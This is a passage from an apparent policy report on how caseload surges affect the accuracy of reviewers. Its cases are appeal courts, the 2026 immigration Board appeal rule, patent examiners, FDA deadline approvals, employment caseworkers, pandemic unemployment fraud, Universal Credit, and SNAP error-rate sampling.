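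Outsiders would have struggled to notice any of this. The Supreme Court looks for circuits that openly apply different rules, but here the written rules for reviewing a trial judge's decision need not change. Huang calls the resulting gaps between courts "silent splits". The same appeal might succeed in one circuit and fail in another because of how many unrelated cases each court had pending. Litigants seem not to have reacted, since they kept filing civil appeals at about the same rate.

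### When a busy reviewer is right to defer

Fewer reversals do not necessarily mean worse decisions. Huang quotes Judge Calvert Magruder's old remark that appeal judges may be more likely than trial judges to be right mainly because they have more time to reflect. If so, a reviewer without that extra time lacks the main reason to prefer her own view to the trial judge's.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that 15 of 100 trial rulings are wrong. An unhurried appeal court that judges every case afresh and is right 95% of the time corrects about 14 of them and wrongly overturns about 4 sound rulings, leaving 5 wrong outcomes. Now suppose heavy caseloads reduce its accuracy to 80%. If it still judges every case afresh, it corrects 12 errors but overturns 17 sound rulings, leaving 20 wrong outcomes, more than the 15 there would have been without review. If it instead reverses only when a mistake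 is obvious, it might correct 6 errors and wrongly overturn one sound ruling, leaving 10 wrong outcomes.

Under these assumptions, the hurried court does best by deferring, and its reversal rate drops from about 18% to 7%. Deferring is a sensible response to overload, but twice as many people get the wrong result as when the court had enough time.

Huang therefore warns that ordering an overloaded court to review more strictly, without giving it more judges, could add errors. He would rather have Congress match the number of judges in each circuit to its workload, or have courts move some class of high-volume cases, not necessarily the class that caused the surge, to a separate track.

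The study does not show whether the courts of 2002 to 2005 were deferring wisely or missing errors they should have caught. Huang's design makes it unlikely that the share of wrong rulings among those appealed changed, so the courts probably changed how they reviewed them. But some of the rulings that were no longer reversed may have been good ones that judges would earlier have overturned by mistake. Answering the question would require re-examining a sample of the affirmed cases without knowing when each court decided them. Huang also cautions against applying his four-point drop to other surges, since cases differ in difficulty and courts may have tipping points.

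### The Board since 2025

A heavy caseload is again putting pressure on the Board. In 2025 the Justice Department moved to cut it to 15 members. The Independent counted 19 at the time of its report, 12 of them appointed by Attorney General Pam Bondi. Meanwhile, the department hired a record number of permanent immigration judges, more than 300, in fiscal year 2026. The Executive Office for Immigration Review, which runs both the immigration courts and the Board, reported that the courts completed nearly 974,000 cases that year and the Board nearly 46,400, the Board's highest total in 20 years (*EOIR Announces Fiscal Year 2026 Significant Accomplishments*, 2026).

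If 19 members each worked 250 eight-hour days, they would have about 49 minutes for each of the 46,400 cases. Fifteen members would have about 39 minutes. These estimates assume that one member decides each case, and they leave out the help of staff lawyers. The Independent also reported that fewer than 10% of immigration judges' decisions over the previous two years had led to an appeal. Even a 5% appeal rate on 974,000 completed cases would produce about 48,700 appeals, more than the Board decided.

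On 6 February 2026 the department issued an interim rule that made dismissal the normal outcome of an appeal. The Board would review a case only if a majority of its permanent members voted within ten days to take it. The rule also cut the time for filing most appeals from 30 days to 10 and barred arguments left out of the initial notice of appeal. Five legal aid organisations sued. On 8 March, the day before the rule was due to take effect, Judge Randolph Moss struck down these three provisions in *Amica Center for Immigrant Rights v. EOIR* because the department had not sought public comment first. Valdez (2026), in *United States to Reinstate Immigration Appeal Restrictions on December 17*, points out that the court did not hold the restrictions themselves unlawful.

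The department then considered 1,615 comments and published a final rule on 17 November 2026 that restores all three provisions for decisions made on or after 17 December. As of 5 December the rule has not taken effect, and the 30-day limit still applies. Lerner (2026), an immigration lawyer, warns in *The BIA Appeal Deadline Becomes 10 Days on December 17* that the government's online edition of the regulations already shows the ten-day text, although the court had set it aside. Under the new rule, people keep 30 days to appeal if an immigration judge rejected their asylum claim on its merits, but not if the judge rejected it on certain threshold grounds, such as applying too late.

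On 23 November, in *Matter of Gomez Pacheco*, the Board overruled its own precedent and held that it has no power to excuse a late appeal, whatever the reason. Six days earlier, the department had defended the short deadline by saying that people who missed it for reasons beyond their control could get an extension in exceptional cases.

### Arguments over the new rule

The department says the rule will speed up appeals and reduce the Board's backlog. It argues that members can still examine the file before a summary dismissal, and that the rule merely lets the Board confirm a judge's decision without a long justification. Huang's idea of adaptive deference gives this argument some support. If 15 members cannot study 46,000 cases properly, they may correct more errors by studying a few thousand well. Appellants whose cases are dismissed can still go to a federal court.

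The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *EOIR and DOJ issue final rule changing BIA administrative appellate review regulations* summarises a comment from fourteen former permanent and temporary Board members, who said the interim rule would replace real examination of the record with near-inevitable dismissals. A commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, also criticises the rule. EconoTimes' *US Cuts Deportation Appeal Deadline to 10 Days, Raising Fairness Concerns* (2026) reports that the commentary calls the rule fundamentally unfair even if it proves lawful, and expects challenges under the Constitution and immigration law.

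The effect of the 2026 rule depends largely on whether the Board would sort appeals by their risk of error. The rule is meant to reserve review for appeals that raise particularly novel or complex legal questions. Palmer, writing about the earlier surge, thought that most asylum denials reaching the Second Circuit, or at least the largest group, rested on findings that the applicant was lying. That court published 41 precedent-setting opinions on such findings between 2002 and July 2006. A mistaken finding of this kind is an error of fact and seldom raises a novel legal question, so the Board would probably dismiss the appeal under the 2026 rule. The members would also have little information when choosing cases, because appellants may file fuller written arguments only if the Board takes the case.

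The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, predicts that cutting back the Board's review would overwhelm the federal courts, as happened in 2002. These courts already face many suits from immigrants contesting their detention. The comparison with 2002 is reasonable, but some features of the new rule weaken it. People who miss the ten-day limit would probably lose access to the federal courts, and the courts may refuse to consider arguments missing from a hastily written notice. Detention could also lower the number of petitions. Palmer says one possible reason for the 2002 surge is that a growing share of deportation orders were against people who were not detained, whereas the present administration has declared almost everyone in the country without permission subject to mandatory detention. A smaller rise than in 2002 would therefore not show that the Board was catching more errors,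 because some people with good cases would never reach a federal court.

A fall in the share of appeals that succeed at the Board would be just as hard to interpret. The Brennan Center counts 87 Board precedents since President Trump returned to office, and all but one narrow immigrants' rights. The Board's membership is largely new and policy has changed, so it could uphold more deportation orders even if every member had ample time for each case.

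The government cannot deport someone while an appeal is pending at the Board, but a petition to a federal court does not stop a deportation unless the court grants a stay. If the Board dismisses an appeal within 15 days, as the new rule generally requires, a court may find any mistake only after the person has been deported.

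## Studies of reviewers given more or less time per case

Huang showed that two overloaded courts overturned fewer rulings, but he had no independent way to tell which rulings were wrong. Some studies of other reviewers come closer to showing whether less time per case leads to more mistakes. In several, the time per case changed for reasons unrelated to the cases. In some, mistakes could be identified later because an office in another country judged the same applications or a product turned out to be harmful.

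### Patent examiners who lose hours with each promotion

Before the US Patent Office grants a patent, an examiner searches earlier patents and publications, known as prior art, to decide whether the invention is new and whether it is obvious, meaning that a skilled person could have put it together from what was already known. One earlier document can show that an invention is not new, but showing that it is obvious takes longer, because the examiner usually has to find several documents that each cover part of the invention and explain why someone would have combined them. Examiners have an average of 19 hours per application, including the time to write rejections and answer the applicant's arguments.

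The law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner must grant one unless they can set out a reason to refuse, and a grant needs almost no justification. This resembles a benefit claim that the agency pays unless it finds a problem. Under the least-work hypothesis, overload should therefore lead to more wrongful approvals. An invalid patent lets its owner charge monopoly prices for something the public already had, or demand licence fees from other inventors.

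The Patent Office sets an examiner's hours per application by technical field and by her federal pay grade. Each promotion cuts those hours by roughly 10 to 15%, so an examiner at grade 14 has about half the time she had at grade 7 for the same application. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, used these cuts to study the effect of time. They obtained staff rosters through freedom of information requests and matched them to 1.4 million applications, handled by about 9,000 examiners, that were filed from March 2001 and decided by July 2012. Supervisors assign applications more or less at random within teams of eight to fifteen, so a promoted examiner does not get easier ones. Frakes and Wasserman compared each examiner's decisions at different grades, which removes lasting differences in leniency between examiners.

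| Grade | Hours for a simple tool | Hours for an artificial intelligence application | Change in grant rate since grade 7 (percentage points) | Same, allowing separately for years of service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| 9 | 17.3 | 39.5 | +3.8 | +2.6 |
| 11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | +7.7 | +3.3 |
| 12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | +11.5 | +4.9 |
| 13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | +14.8 | +6.6 |
| 13, with partial authority to sign | 11.0 | 25.3 | +16.8 | +8.4 |
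| 14 | 10.2 | 23.4 | +18.6 | +10.3 |

Examiners granted 68% of all applications in the period, so a rise of 10 to 19 points is large. Examiners at higher grades also seem to have searched less. On the average issued patent, examiners supplied 55% of the listed prior art and applicants supplied the rest. The examiners' share fell by five points between grades 7 and 14, or by two points after allowing for years of service. This is a crude measure of searching, and it covers only applications that became patents. Obviousness rejections, which take the most time, fell by about five points as a share of all rejections.

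Frakes and Wasserman tested whether the extra grants were harmless, which they would be if junior examiners had been refusing good inventions. They studied 172,103 American patents whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices apply similar standards but spend more on each application. Patents that an examiner issued at grade 14 were seven percentage points less likely to be granted in both Europe and Japan than patents the same examiner had issued at grade 7.

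The seven-point drop is an average across all the patents an examiner grants, so the extra patents granted at the higher grade may be much weaker than the drop suggests. Suppose an examiner grants 60 of 100 applications at grade 7 and 70 at grade 14. If 48% of the 60 and 41% of the 70 also succeed in both Europe and Japan, that is about 29 patents each time, so almost none of the ten extra grants succeeded in both places. This estimate is rough because it treats inventions filed in all three places as typical, and a refusal abroad doesn't prove that an American patent is invalid. Still, it suggests that the extra patents were worse than the others.

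### What else changes with a promotion

Senior examiners also work with less supervision, so they might grant more patents because they are slacking. A colleague must sign off all of an examiner's work until she earns partial signing authority at grade 13 and full authority at grade 14. But the grant rate also rose at earlier promotions, which reduce the time per application without changing formal supervision. Frakes and Wasserman acknowledge that supervisors may informally relax their checks before grade 13. They still think lost time is the better explanation, because obviousness rejections fell most and an examiner who was slacking would have no particular reason to neglect those.

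The timing of changes in grant rates supports the same conclusion. An examiner's grant rate jumps when she is promoted, then drifts down while she stays at the same grade. By her ninth year at grade 14, it is more than five percentage points lower than when she arrived. Pay can't explain this, since salaries keep rising within a grade. The Office also doesn't seem to favor lenient examiners for promotion, since those who rise fastest start with lower grant rates. The most likely explanation is that examiners slowly get better at building a case for refusal, and each promotion then takes away some of the time they need to do it.

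The estimates are least reliable for the lower grades. Most examiners in those grades are promoted within a year, so separating the effect of review time from the effect of experience depends on the minority who are promoted more slowly.

In *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, Frakes and Wasserman (2020) revisited the question using exact promotion dates and a narrower set of patents. Drug companies usually patent a new active ingredient first and later patent secondary features, such as the dose or whether the drug comes as a capsule or a gel. Secondary patents can keep cheaper generic versions off the market for longer, because a generic manufacturer must by law wait for the listed patents to expire or challenge them in court.

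After a promotion, the estimated likelihood that an examiner's secondary patents were valid fell by ten points. There was no such drop for patents on active ingredients. The Office has long had good tools for searching chemical structures, so an examiner can check an active ingredient quickly, but a claim about a new way of taking a known drug takes longer to judge.

Within a year of the promotion, however, the validity of the secondary patents had returned to its earlier level, although the examiner's hours had not been restored. Frakes and Wasserman attribute this to growing skill. If so, people can adapt to a single cut in time. But the recovery could also mean that the disruption of moving to a new grade caused some of the earlier decline. Their second test helps because it involves no promotion. In February 2010 the Office gave every examiner two more hours per application, and the validity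 measure rose.

Time pressure can lead examiners to reject applications as well as approve them. In *Senator Tillis Questions for Professor Wasserman*, her written answers to a US senator, Wasserman reports that examiners close to a deadline often issue hasty rejections. Because these are not final, the applicant replies and the examiner has to review the case again, so a hasty rejection saves time at first but creates more work later. Using five more years of data, she estimates that doubling examination time would save 0.56 rounds per application. At $2,500 a round and 430,000 applications a year, applicants would save about $602 million a year.

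### Whether to spend the hours before or after

The legal scholar Mark Lemley argued in 2001 that the Patent Office should not try to examine every application thoroughly. Few patents are ever litigated or licensed, so he thought it cheaper to let courts look closely at the few that matter. He would accept a weak first check and rely on a second check that only contested cases receive. An agency facing a surge in cases could likewise argue for relying on appeals to catch its errors.

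The argument depends on how much harm an uncontested mistake does. Frakes and Wasserman think it does considerable harm in the case of secondary drug patents. They estimate that 50% more examination time would make such a patent ten percentage points less likely to be invalid. Adding that time to one year's reviews would bring generic drugs to market earlier by a total of 18.5 years across all products. Patients and insurers would gain far more than the examiners would cost, and the saving in legal fees alone would be at least nearly double that cost.

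These are rough estimates, and drugs are a favourable case for early checking because a listed patent blocks competitors until someone defeats it. Across all technologies, the stakes per patent are lower, but there are more patents. Wasserman estimates that doubling examiners' time would reduce the number of patents by roughly 80,000 a year. She proposes raising examination fees to pay for the extra time, and abolishing the fee that applicants pay only when a patent issues, which gives the Office a financial interest in granting patents.

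### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have a deadline for each application, whereas patent examiners have a set number of hours. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees towards the cost of reviewing their products, and in return the agency promises to decide nine in ten applications on time. The deadline for ordinary drugs was 12 months, cut to 10 in 1997, and the deadline for priority drugs is six months. By 2008 the fees covered about half of the $680 million the agency spent on new drug reviews, so missing the targets put a lot of money at risk.

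In March 2008 the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs the FDA approved just before its deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later. Of the drugs approved close to a deadline, 14% were later withdrawn for safety reasons or given a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label, compared with 3% of the others.

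The FDA said the data contained mistakes. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five warnings but replied that the agency's own records had "missed a whole bunch". According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, his corrected figures for 1993 to 2005 were 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others.

That is about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. The finding held after the correction, since a gap this wide would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. But the correction reduced the ratio from nearly five to one to three to one, even though it involved only a handful of warnings.

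Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, extended the data to drugs approved up to 2007 and first showed that the deadlines affected the timing of reviewers' decisions. After 1992, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and nearly twelve times as likely as in the eighth. This sixth-month peak did not exist before the law.

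They then compared 337 drugs, separating those approved in the last two months before the deadline from the rest. The drugs approved close to the deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a later black box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Companies also stopped selling particular doses of these drugs more often, but that difference could have been due to chance.

Difficult drugs may be the ones still undecided as the deadline approaches, and they would then cause more trouble later even if nobody hurried. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the drug's priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same condition and the company's experience. They also matched deadline drugs with drugs the agency had approved at a similar point in the review before 1992, when no deadline applied, and reached similar results. These checks make this explanation less likely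 but do not rule it out, because a reviewer may have had doubts about a drug that none of these variables captures.

Critics at the agency still dispute the finding, and some later researchers have questioned how robust the original result was. But it is supported by a separate analysis with a longer follow-up, whose abstract appears in PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*. Over a median of 11.7 years, 32% of the new medicines in that study had a safety event after approval, and the rate was 1.9 times as high among those approved near a deadline (likely range 1.19 to 3.05). This effect is smaller than the early estimates and probably a better guide to the true size.

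A late rush can do harm even when the review as a whole has been long. The agency settles the label, dose and warnings in the last weeks, and Carpenter's group suspects that these final steps suffer most. If so, average hours per case would be a poor warning sign. The pattern appeared even though the FDA's drug review centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, partly funded by the fees that came with the deadlines.

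### The December rush

Regulators also hurry when no rule requires it. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) covers drug approvals in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 15% of approvals in the United States and 21% in the other places combined, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly across the year. Approvals also bunched at the ends of months. They rose in the week before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and in the week before the Lunar New Year only in the Asian countries.

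Holidays make a good test because there is no reason for the quality of drug applications to vary with local customs. The FDA's official calendar doesn't explain the pattern, since its reporting year ends in September and there was no matching December target. Companies also didn't appear to time their applications to land in December. Cohen and colleagues conclude that reviewers like to finish pending work before a break.

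Drugs approved in these rushes had more reports of hospital stays, life-threatening reactions and deaths. The busiest Decembers came in years when few drugs had been approved earlier, and drugs approved in those Decembers had even more of these reports. This is the closest the drug studies come to measuring a surge, but the data cover only approvals. Without the dates of refusals, it is unclear whether reviewers had more cases or only felt behind.

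Adverse reaction reports are also an imperfect measure of harm, since popular drugs generate more of them. The harm might be worth accepting if regulators are generally too cautious, because patients benefit from earlier access to useful medicines. Cohen and colleagues could not measure that benefit. They estimated the harm at 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year, a range so wide that it mainly shows how much the estimate depends on the assumptions. They point out that even a regulator that should be more lenient has no reason to be lenient only in the last week of the month.

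### Judges and employment offices with fewer cases

Most of these reviewers had their time per case cut or were working to a deadline. Whether reviewers check more carefully when they get more time is a separate question.

When registrars were appointed in Israel's civil courts in 2012, judges' civil caseload fell. The judges put more effort into each case, and outcomes shifted towards plaintiffs. A plaintiff ordinarily has to prove the claim, so a judge with little time may find it easier to leave things as they are. This is consistent with Huang's finding that the party asking for a change lost more often in American appeal courts when they were flooded with cases. The direction of the change doesn't show which outcomes were correct in either country.

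One randomised trial comes from an employment office in Vienna. Caseworkers in such offices help unemployed people find jobs, but they also check that claimants are looking for work and can suspend the benefits of those who aren't. The Vienna office served people who had been out of work for at least six months or were hard to place for other reasons. In 2015 the Austrian employment service reorganised it into two departments. One took only clients born in January, February or March, with about 100 per caseworker. The other took everyone else, with about 260 per caseworker, a number that rose as unemployment grew. Birth month is unrelated to job prospects, so the two groups differed only slightly at the start.

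Clients of the less busy department averaged 2.4 more contacts with their caseworker during the year, an increase of two-thirds, and received more than twice as many job referrals. They were also 3.7 percentage points more likely to have their benefits suspended for breaking job-search rules. The share who left unemployment within a year was 7.7 points higher, with about 4.8 points from people finding work and 3.0 from people leaving the labour force.

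More time therefore produced more checking as well as more help. Caseworkers with 260 clients were presumably letting some breaches pass, as the least-work hypothesis predicts when a benefit continues until somebody objects. But the trial did not establish whether the additional suspensions were justified. A client who gets twice as many referrals has twice as many chances to turn one down, so suspensions may have risen partly because caseworkers made more frequent demands of people who were no less diligent than before.

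The same doubt applies to the departures from the labour force. Among women and foreigners, lower caseloads significantly increased time spent outside the labour force but not time in work. The additional scrutiny may have removed people who were not really looking for a job, or it may have worn down people who were entitled to support. In a benefit claims system, the first would correspond to fewer wrongful approvals and the second to more wrongful refusals.

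The financial results were clearer. Staff and extra training programmes cost €390 per client, while lower benefit spending and higher tax and social security payments were worth €1,465, a net public gain of €1,075. A claimant who became discouraged and stopped claiming would count as a saving, just as one who found a job would. Part of the difference between the departments also came from worsening conditions in the busier one, although a comparison with Vienna's other offices found no sign that the experiment itself had harmed its clients.

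An earlier German pilot was larger but not randomised. The federal employment agency added 490 caseworkers in 14 offices, and researchers compared changes at these offices with changes at similar ones. Unemployment fell in the areas with more staff, people found work sooner, and the offices recorded more vacancies. They also imposed more sanctions, as in Vienna. The two studies have different weaknesses, but both indicate that heavy caseloads reduce monitoring as well as help for jobseekers.

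### A surge that did not change who got served

In 2020, the pandemic pushed many people in Denmark into unemployment at once. A study of more than 380,000 unemployed people found no fall in service to those of non-Western descent. This does not fit Lipsky's expectation that overloaded workers fall back on stereotypes, which would mean that a surge hits unpopular groups hardest.

This null result deserves weight because the study was large enough that a substantial drop would have been hard to miss. The pressure was real, and prejudice against the group was a plausible risk. The result supports the more hopeful view that professional norms, or rules about who must receive what, can hold when caseloads rise sharply. It also agrees with a finding from Vienna, where the additional meetings and job referrals reached every subgroup of clients that the researchers examined.

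The Danish result is more about fairness between groups than the accuracy of checks. A caseworker can treat everyone alike while examining each person's circumstances less closely, so an agency could pass the Danish test and still wrongly approve more cases. The patent studies measure accuracy but include nothing comparable to ethnic descent.

### Better checks from the same hours

Some of the evidence suggests ways to protect review quality without hiring. Patent examiners refused more applications the longer they stayed at one grade, which suggests that practice partly makes up for missing time and that keeping experienced staff should help. But the Patent Office keeps promoting examiners to grades with fewer hours per application, which offsets some of what they have learned. Frakes and Wasserman therefore doubt that retaining examiners would raise quality as much as many people believe.

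Better tools can also reduce the time reviewers need. Patents on active ingredients held up after promotions left examiners with less time, because examiners could search a well-organised record of chemical structures. Such tools help when the reviewer's main task is to look something up. Deciding whether a new capsule is an obvious variation on an old tablet still takes judgment, and the amount of time examiners had did affect those decisions.

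For the drug rushes, Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring agencies to spread approvals more evenly over the year. They also propose a "holding tank", in which some drugs approved during a busy period would wait for a second review before going on sale. The second review takes staff time too, but the agency could schedule it for a quiet month. Patients would wait longer for the good drugs in the tank, so the idea is worthwhile only if the agency can identify the approvals most likely to be wrong.

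## Error rates in benefit programmes during surges and staff shortages

The studies of patent examiners and drug reviewers could compare people who had less time with people who had more. Benefit programmes seldom allow that comparison, because a recession or a pandemic hits every office at once. They do estimate each year what share of their spending was paid in error, and these estimates show how a programme's error rate changes during a surge. But the rate can rise because caseworkers hurried, the rules changed, organised fraudsters arrived or reviewers began counting errors differently. In the United States, the estimates for unemployment insurance and SNAP also stopped in 2020, when they would have been most informative.

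### Auditors sent to process claims

New unemployment claims in six American states rose from about 1.8 million in the first quarter of 2020 to almost 5.3 million in the second, a 199% increase. *COVID-19* (2024), a report from the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General, presents a contractor's examination of how the six states coped. The states had little spare capacity before the surge. Labor Department officials told the auditors that in early 2020 claims were at their lowest in decades and federal administrative funding was also historically low. Arizona reported in its fiscal 2020 plan that it had 34 adjudicators with full caseloads and needed 54.

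The states then hired quickly. Average staffing rose from 873 positions to 2,060 between April and June 2020, a 2.4-fold increase, while claims tripled. Claims per position therefore rose by about a quarter, but this understates the strain because the new staff arrived during the quarter and still had to learn the rules. Five of the six states said they did not have enough staff. From April 2020 to September 2021, the six states paid 70% of first claims within 21 days, against a federal standard of 87% for ordinary claims. Almost 1.6 million people waited more than 21 days.

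On 18 March 2020 the department allowed states to suspend Benefit Accuracy Measurement, the weekly audit of sampled claims, from April to June and move its investigators to claims processing. The department later defended this as common sense because the investigators already knew the rules and could decide claims at once, and separate units handled fraud prevention. The inspector general accepted the point about fraud units but objected that nobody had worked out beforehand whether the move would help. In the quarter without audits, four of the six states still missed the standard of paying 87% of claims on time, with rates between 59% and 86%. This does not show that the move was useless, since they might have been even slower without the investigators.

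The damage to measurement is easier to see. The department reported an improper payment rate of 9.17% for the year to June 2020, at the bottom of its 18-year range. The audits behind that figure covered only the nine months to March. About three-quarters of the year's payments went out in the next three months, and nobody audited a sample of them. If payments in that quarter had been improper at the same rate as over the following twelve months, the full-year rate would have been about 16%.

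| Payments covered | Who measured | Improper payment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Regular programme, year to June 2020 (no audits after March) | Labor Department sample | 9.17% |
| Pandemic benefits in four states, March to September 2020 | Inspector general's case review | 42.4% |
| Regular programme, July 2020 to June 2021 | Labor Department sample | 18.71% |
| Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, reported in August 2023 | Labor Department | 35.9% |

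Pandemic Unemployment Assistance was a new programme for the self-employed and others who did not qualify for ordinary unemployment insurance. Its 35.9% improper payment rate consisted of 17 points of overpayments, 1.5 of underpayments, and 17.4 of payments that counted as improper because the files did not show whether the claimant was entitled to them. The share known to be wrong was therefore about 18.5%, roughly the same as in the regular programme, and the true share could be anywhere between that and 35.9%.

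### What the inspector general blamed

*COVID-19* (2022), from the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General, reviewed 214 randomly selected cases in California, Georgia, Kentucky and Michigan and found improper payments in 118. Projected to the four states, improper payments came to $30.4 billion out of $71.7 billion, or 42.4%, with $9.9 billion going to likely fraudsters. The department's own sample had put the improper payment rate in the same states at 15.6% in the three years before the pandemic, with fraud at 2.8%. The inspector general had picked the states partly because they looked risky, and did not project the result to the whole country.

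The audit gave four causes: states skipped required eligibility checks, federal guidance came too late, the new programme accepted claimants' own word, and the department had suspended the accuracy sample.

The third cause has the best evidence. For its first nine months, Pandemic Unemployment Assistance did not require claimants to prove any earnings. The auditors found likely fraud in 22 of the 98 cases they tested from that programme, compared with 3 of 116 regular claims. The same overloaded state agencies handled both, so staff shortages alone cannot explain the gap. Fraudsters choose the easiest target, and some would have tried the regular programme if the new one had been stricter. Even so, removing a check seems to have done more damage here than rushing one.

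One claimant in the sample had filed from a three-bedroom house that was also the address on 90 other claims. The auditors used shared addresses and email accounts to link that person to 235 other claims in three states. California paid $1.57 million on 87 of those claims, and stopped paying on the sampled claim 164 days after the first payment. A simple comparison of addresses would have flagged the house without a caseworker having to weigh evidence.

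Michigan had the highest improper payment rate of the four, 67.9%, but a likely fraud rate of only 3.9%. Its form for the new programme left out the required question about whether the claimant was able and available to work. Every payment made on that form was improper, including payments to people who could have truthfully answered yes. The state corrected the mistake in June 2020, after paying out billions. Because the mistake was in how the check was set up, spending an extra hour on each case would not have prevented it.

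It is hard to blame improper payments on the suspension of the accuracy sample, which measures errors after the money has gone and does not block payments. Even without the suspension, investigators would have had the usual 120 days to finish, and might not have reported on April to June 2020 until the end of October. By the end of July, states had already drawn about $281 billion for the pandemic programmes, more than they would draw in the following eight months. The suspension did leave the government unable to say afterwards how much it had lost, and it delayed the evidence about which checks were failing.

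Congress restored a check at the end of 2020 by requiring proof of past work, but the state did not always apply it. The auditors picked 40 cases from early 2021 and found that the state had paid 18 of them without that proof. They chose the cases by judgment rather than at random, so the proportion is only a rough guide.

The pattern fits the least-work hypothesis, which predicts more wrongful approvals when an agency pays unless it finds a problem. But Congress and the Labor Department had decided in advance to pay first, and the federal budget office had told agencies to put speed ahead of other aims while still guarding against fraud. The approvals did not come mainly from tired caseworkers skipping checks on their own. Many people who lost their income that spring were better off because agencies paid first.

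### Universal Credit after the checks returned

Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, had a similar surge, but there the government kept publishing estimates of its losses. The number of people on it roughly doubled, from 3 million in March 2020 to 6 million a year later. Jobcentres closed to most visitors. The Department for Work and Pensions, which runs the benefit, accepted weaker proof of identity and took claimants' word on matters such as rent, an approach it called "trust and protect".

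The department estimated that overpayments rose from 9.4% of Universal Credit spending in 2019–20 to 14.5% in 2020–21. Nearly all of the increase came from fraud by claimants rather than honest mistakes. Some checks continued without staff time because the tax authority automatically passes employers' payroll data to the department, but claimants could more easily hide savings, a partner or self-employed income.

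Universal Credit losses stayed high long after jobcentres reopened, at 14.7% in 2021–22 and 12.4% in 2023–24. Payments continue each month unless something prompts a review, so a claim wrongly approved in April 2020 could keep costing money for years. The rate fell to 9.7% in 2024–25, while the department was expanding a programme in which staff re-examine existing claims. Some of the bad claims would have ended anyway, so re-examination probably explains only part of the fall. The British figures suggest that relaxing first-line checks for a few months can create several years of work for second-line staff.

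### How SNAP samples its errors

SNAP's quality sample produces the longest of these series. The Kansas Legislative Division of Post Audit's *Reviewing Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Payment Error Rates and Benefit Card Transactions* (2026) describes how the sample works in Kansas. Each month the state agency draws about 90 payments at random. A reviewer who had no part in the case goes back through the documents and interviews the household or others who know its circumstances. The agency must review at least 1,020 payments a year, and USDA then re-checks some of them.

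The payment error rate adds up every kind of mistake without letting them cancel out:

payment error rate = (benefits to ineligible households + overpayments to eligible ones + underpayments) ÷ all benefits issued

In an example from FRAC, a state issues $10 million in benefits in a month. It pays $200,000 of that to ineligible households, overpays some eligible households by $300,000 and underpays others by $100,000. Its error rate is 6%, although its net loss is 4%.

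In fiscal 2025, errors below $57 a month did not count towards the error rate. The Foundation for Government Accountability (2025), which campaigns for stricter rules, argues that this threshold hides a great deal of misspending, and cites federal auditors who found that smaller errors made up 38% of misspent dollars in 2013. FRAC replies that pursuing small errors would take staff time away from larger ones. The threshold affects the level of the rate more than its trend, since it now rises with food prices.

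In Kansas, 286 of the 2,165 payments sampled for fiscal 2023 and 2024 had errors large enough to count. Five in six were overpayments, and 113 went to households that did not qualify at all. The state's reviewers attributed about half of the errors to staff and half to recipients.

| Fiscal year | National payment error rate |
|---|---|
| 2009 | 4.36% |
| 2013 | 3.20% |
| 2014 | 3.66% |
| 2015 and 2016 | None published |
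| 2018 | 6.80% |
| 2019 | 7.36% |
| 2020 and 2021 | None published |
| 2022 | 11.54% |
| 2023 | 11.68% |
| 2024 | 10.93% |
| 2025 | 10.62% |

### A record low in a record year

After the 2008 financial crisis, SNAP grew to serve an average of 47.6 million people a month in fiscal 2013, the most in its history. The programme also reported its lowest error rate ever that year, according to Senate testimony by Harden, an assistant inspector general at USDA. This early part of the series looks like strong evidence against the idea that surges weaken checks.

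Some of the decline had innocent causes. Households had to report changes less often, and many states stopped checking savings, which removed categories of possible error. But the consultants whom the USDA Office of Inspector General criticised in 2015 probably contributed too. They taught reviewers to re-examine any case in which they had found an error until they had explored every way of calling it correct. Reviewers did not re-examine cases that had passed. In one case, a reviewer found an overpayment of $164. The consultant suggested averaging the household's child support over a longer period and asking about childcare costs that the household had never reported, which reduced the error to $84.

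Seven of the eight audited states hired a consultant at state level, and their reported error rates fell by an average of 55% from the year before the hiring to the year after. Wisconsin's fell from 7.38% to 1.11%. The director of one state's programme told the auditors that the bias was "an inevitable consequence of States competing against each other for bonus money".

USDA then examined every state's sampling. It found data problems in 42 of 53 state agencies and could not calculate a national error rate for 2015, according to its *SNAP Payment Error Rates*. It published none for 2016 either. Agri-Pulse's *States fiddle with SNAP error rates to win bonuses from USDA* reports that seven of the eight states with the lowest rates in 2014 had been clients of the same consulting firm. By April 2020, five state agencies, the firm and its owner had settled claims that samples had been manipulated,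 and the government had recovered more than $36 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Louisiana Department of Children and Family Services Agrees to Pay*. No court found anyone liable.

National error rates were much higher when they resumed, at 6.80% in 2018 compared with 3.66% in 2014. Some of that rise may be real, but there was no surge in those years, and more honest counting probably explains most of it. If so, a change in reviewers' behaviour raised the rate by about three points, compared with about four over the pandemic years. The low rates of 2009 to 2014 therefore cannot show whether accuracy held up during the surge in claims.

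Holmstrom and Milgrom describe workers who neglect what nobody measures. States facing bonuses and fines went further and influenced how their performance was measured. Congress abolished the bonuses in 2018, but the Kansas audit shows that states still draw and review the sample first.

### Why the rate rose after the pandemic

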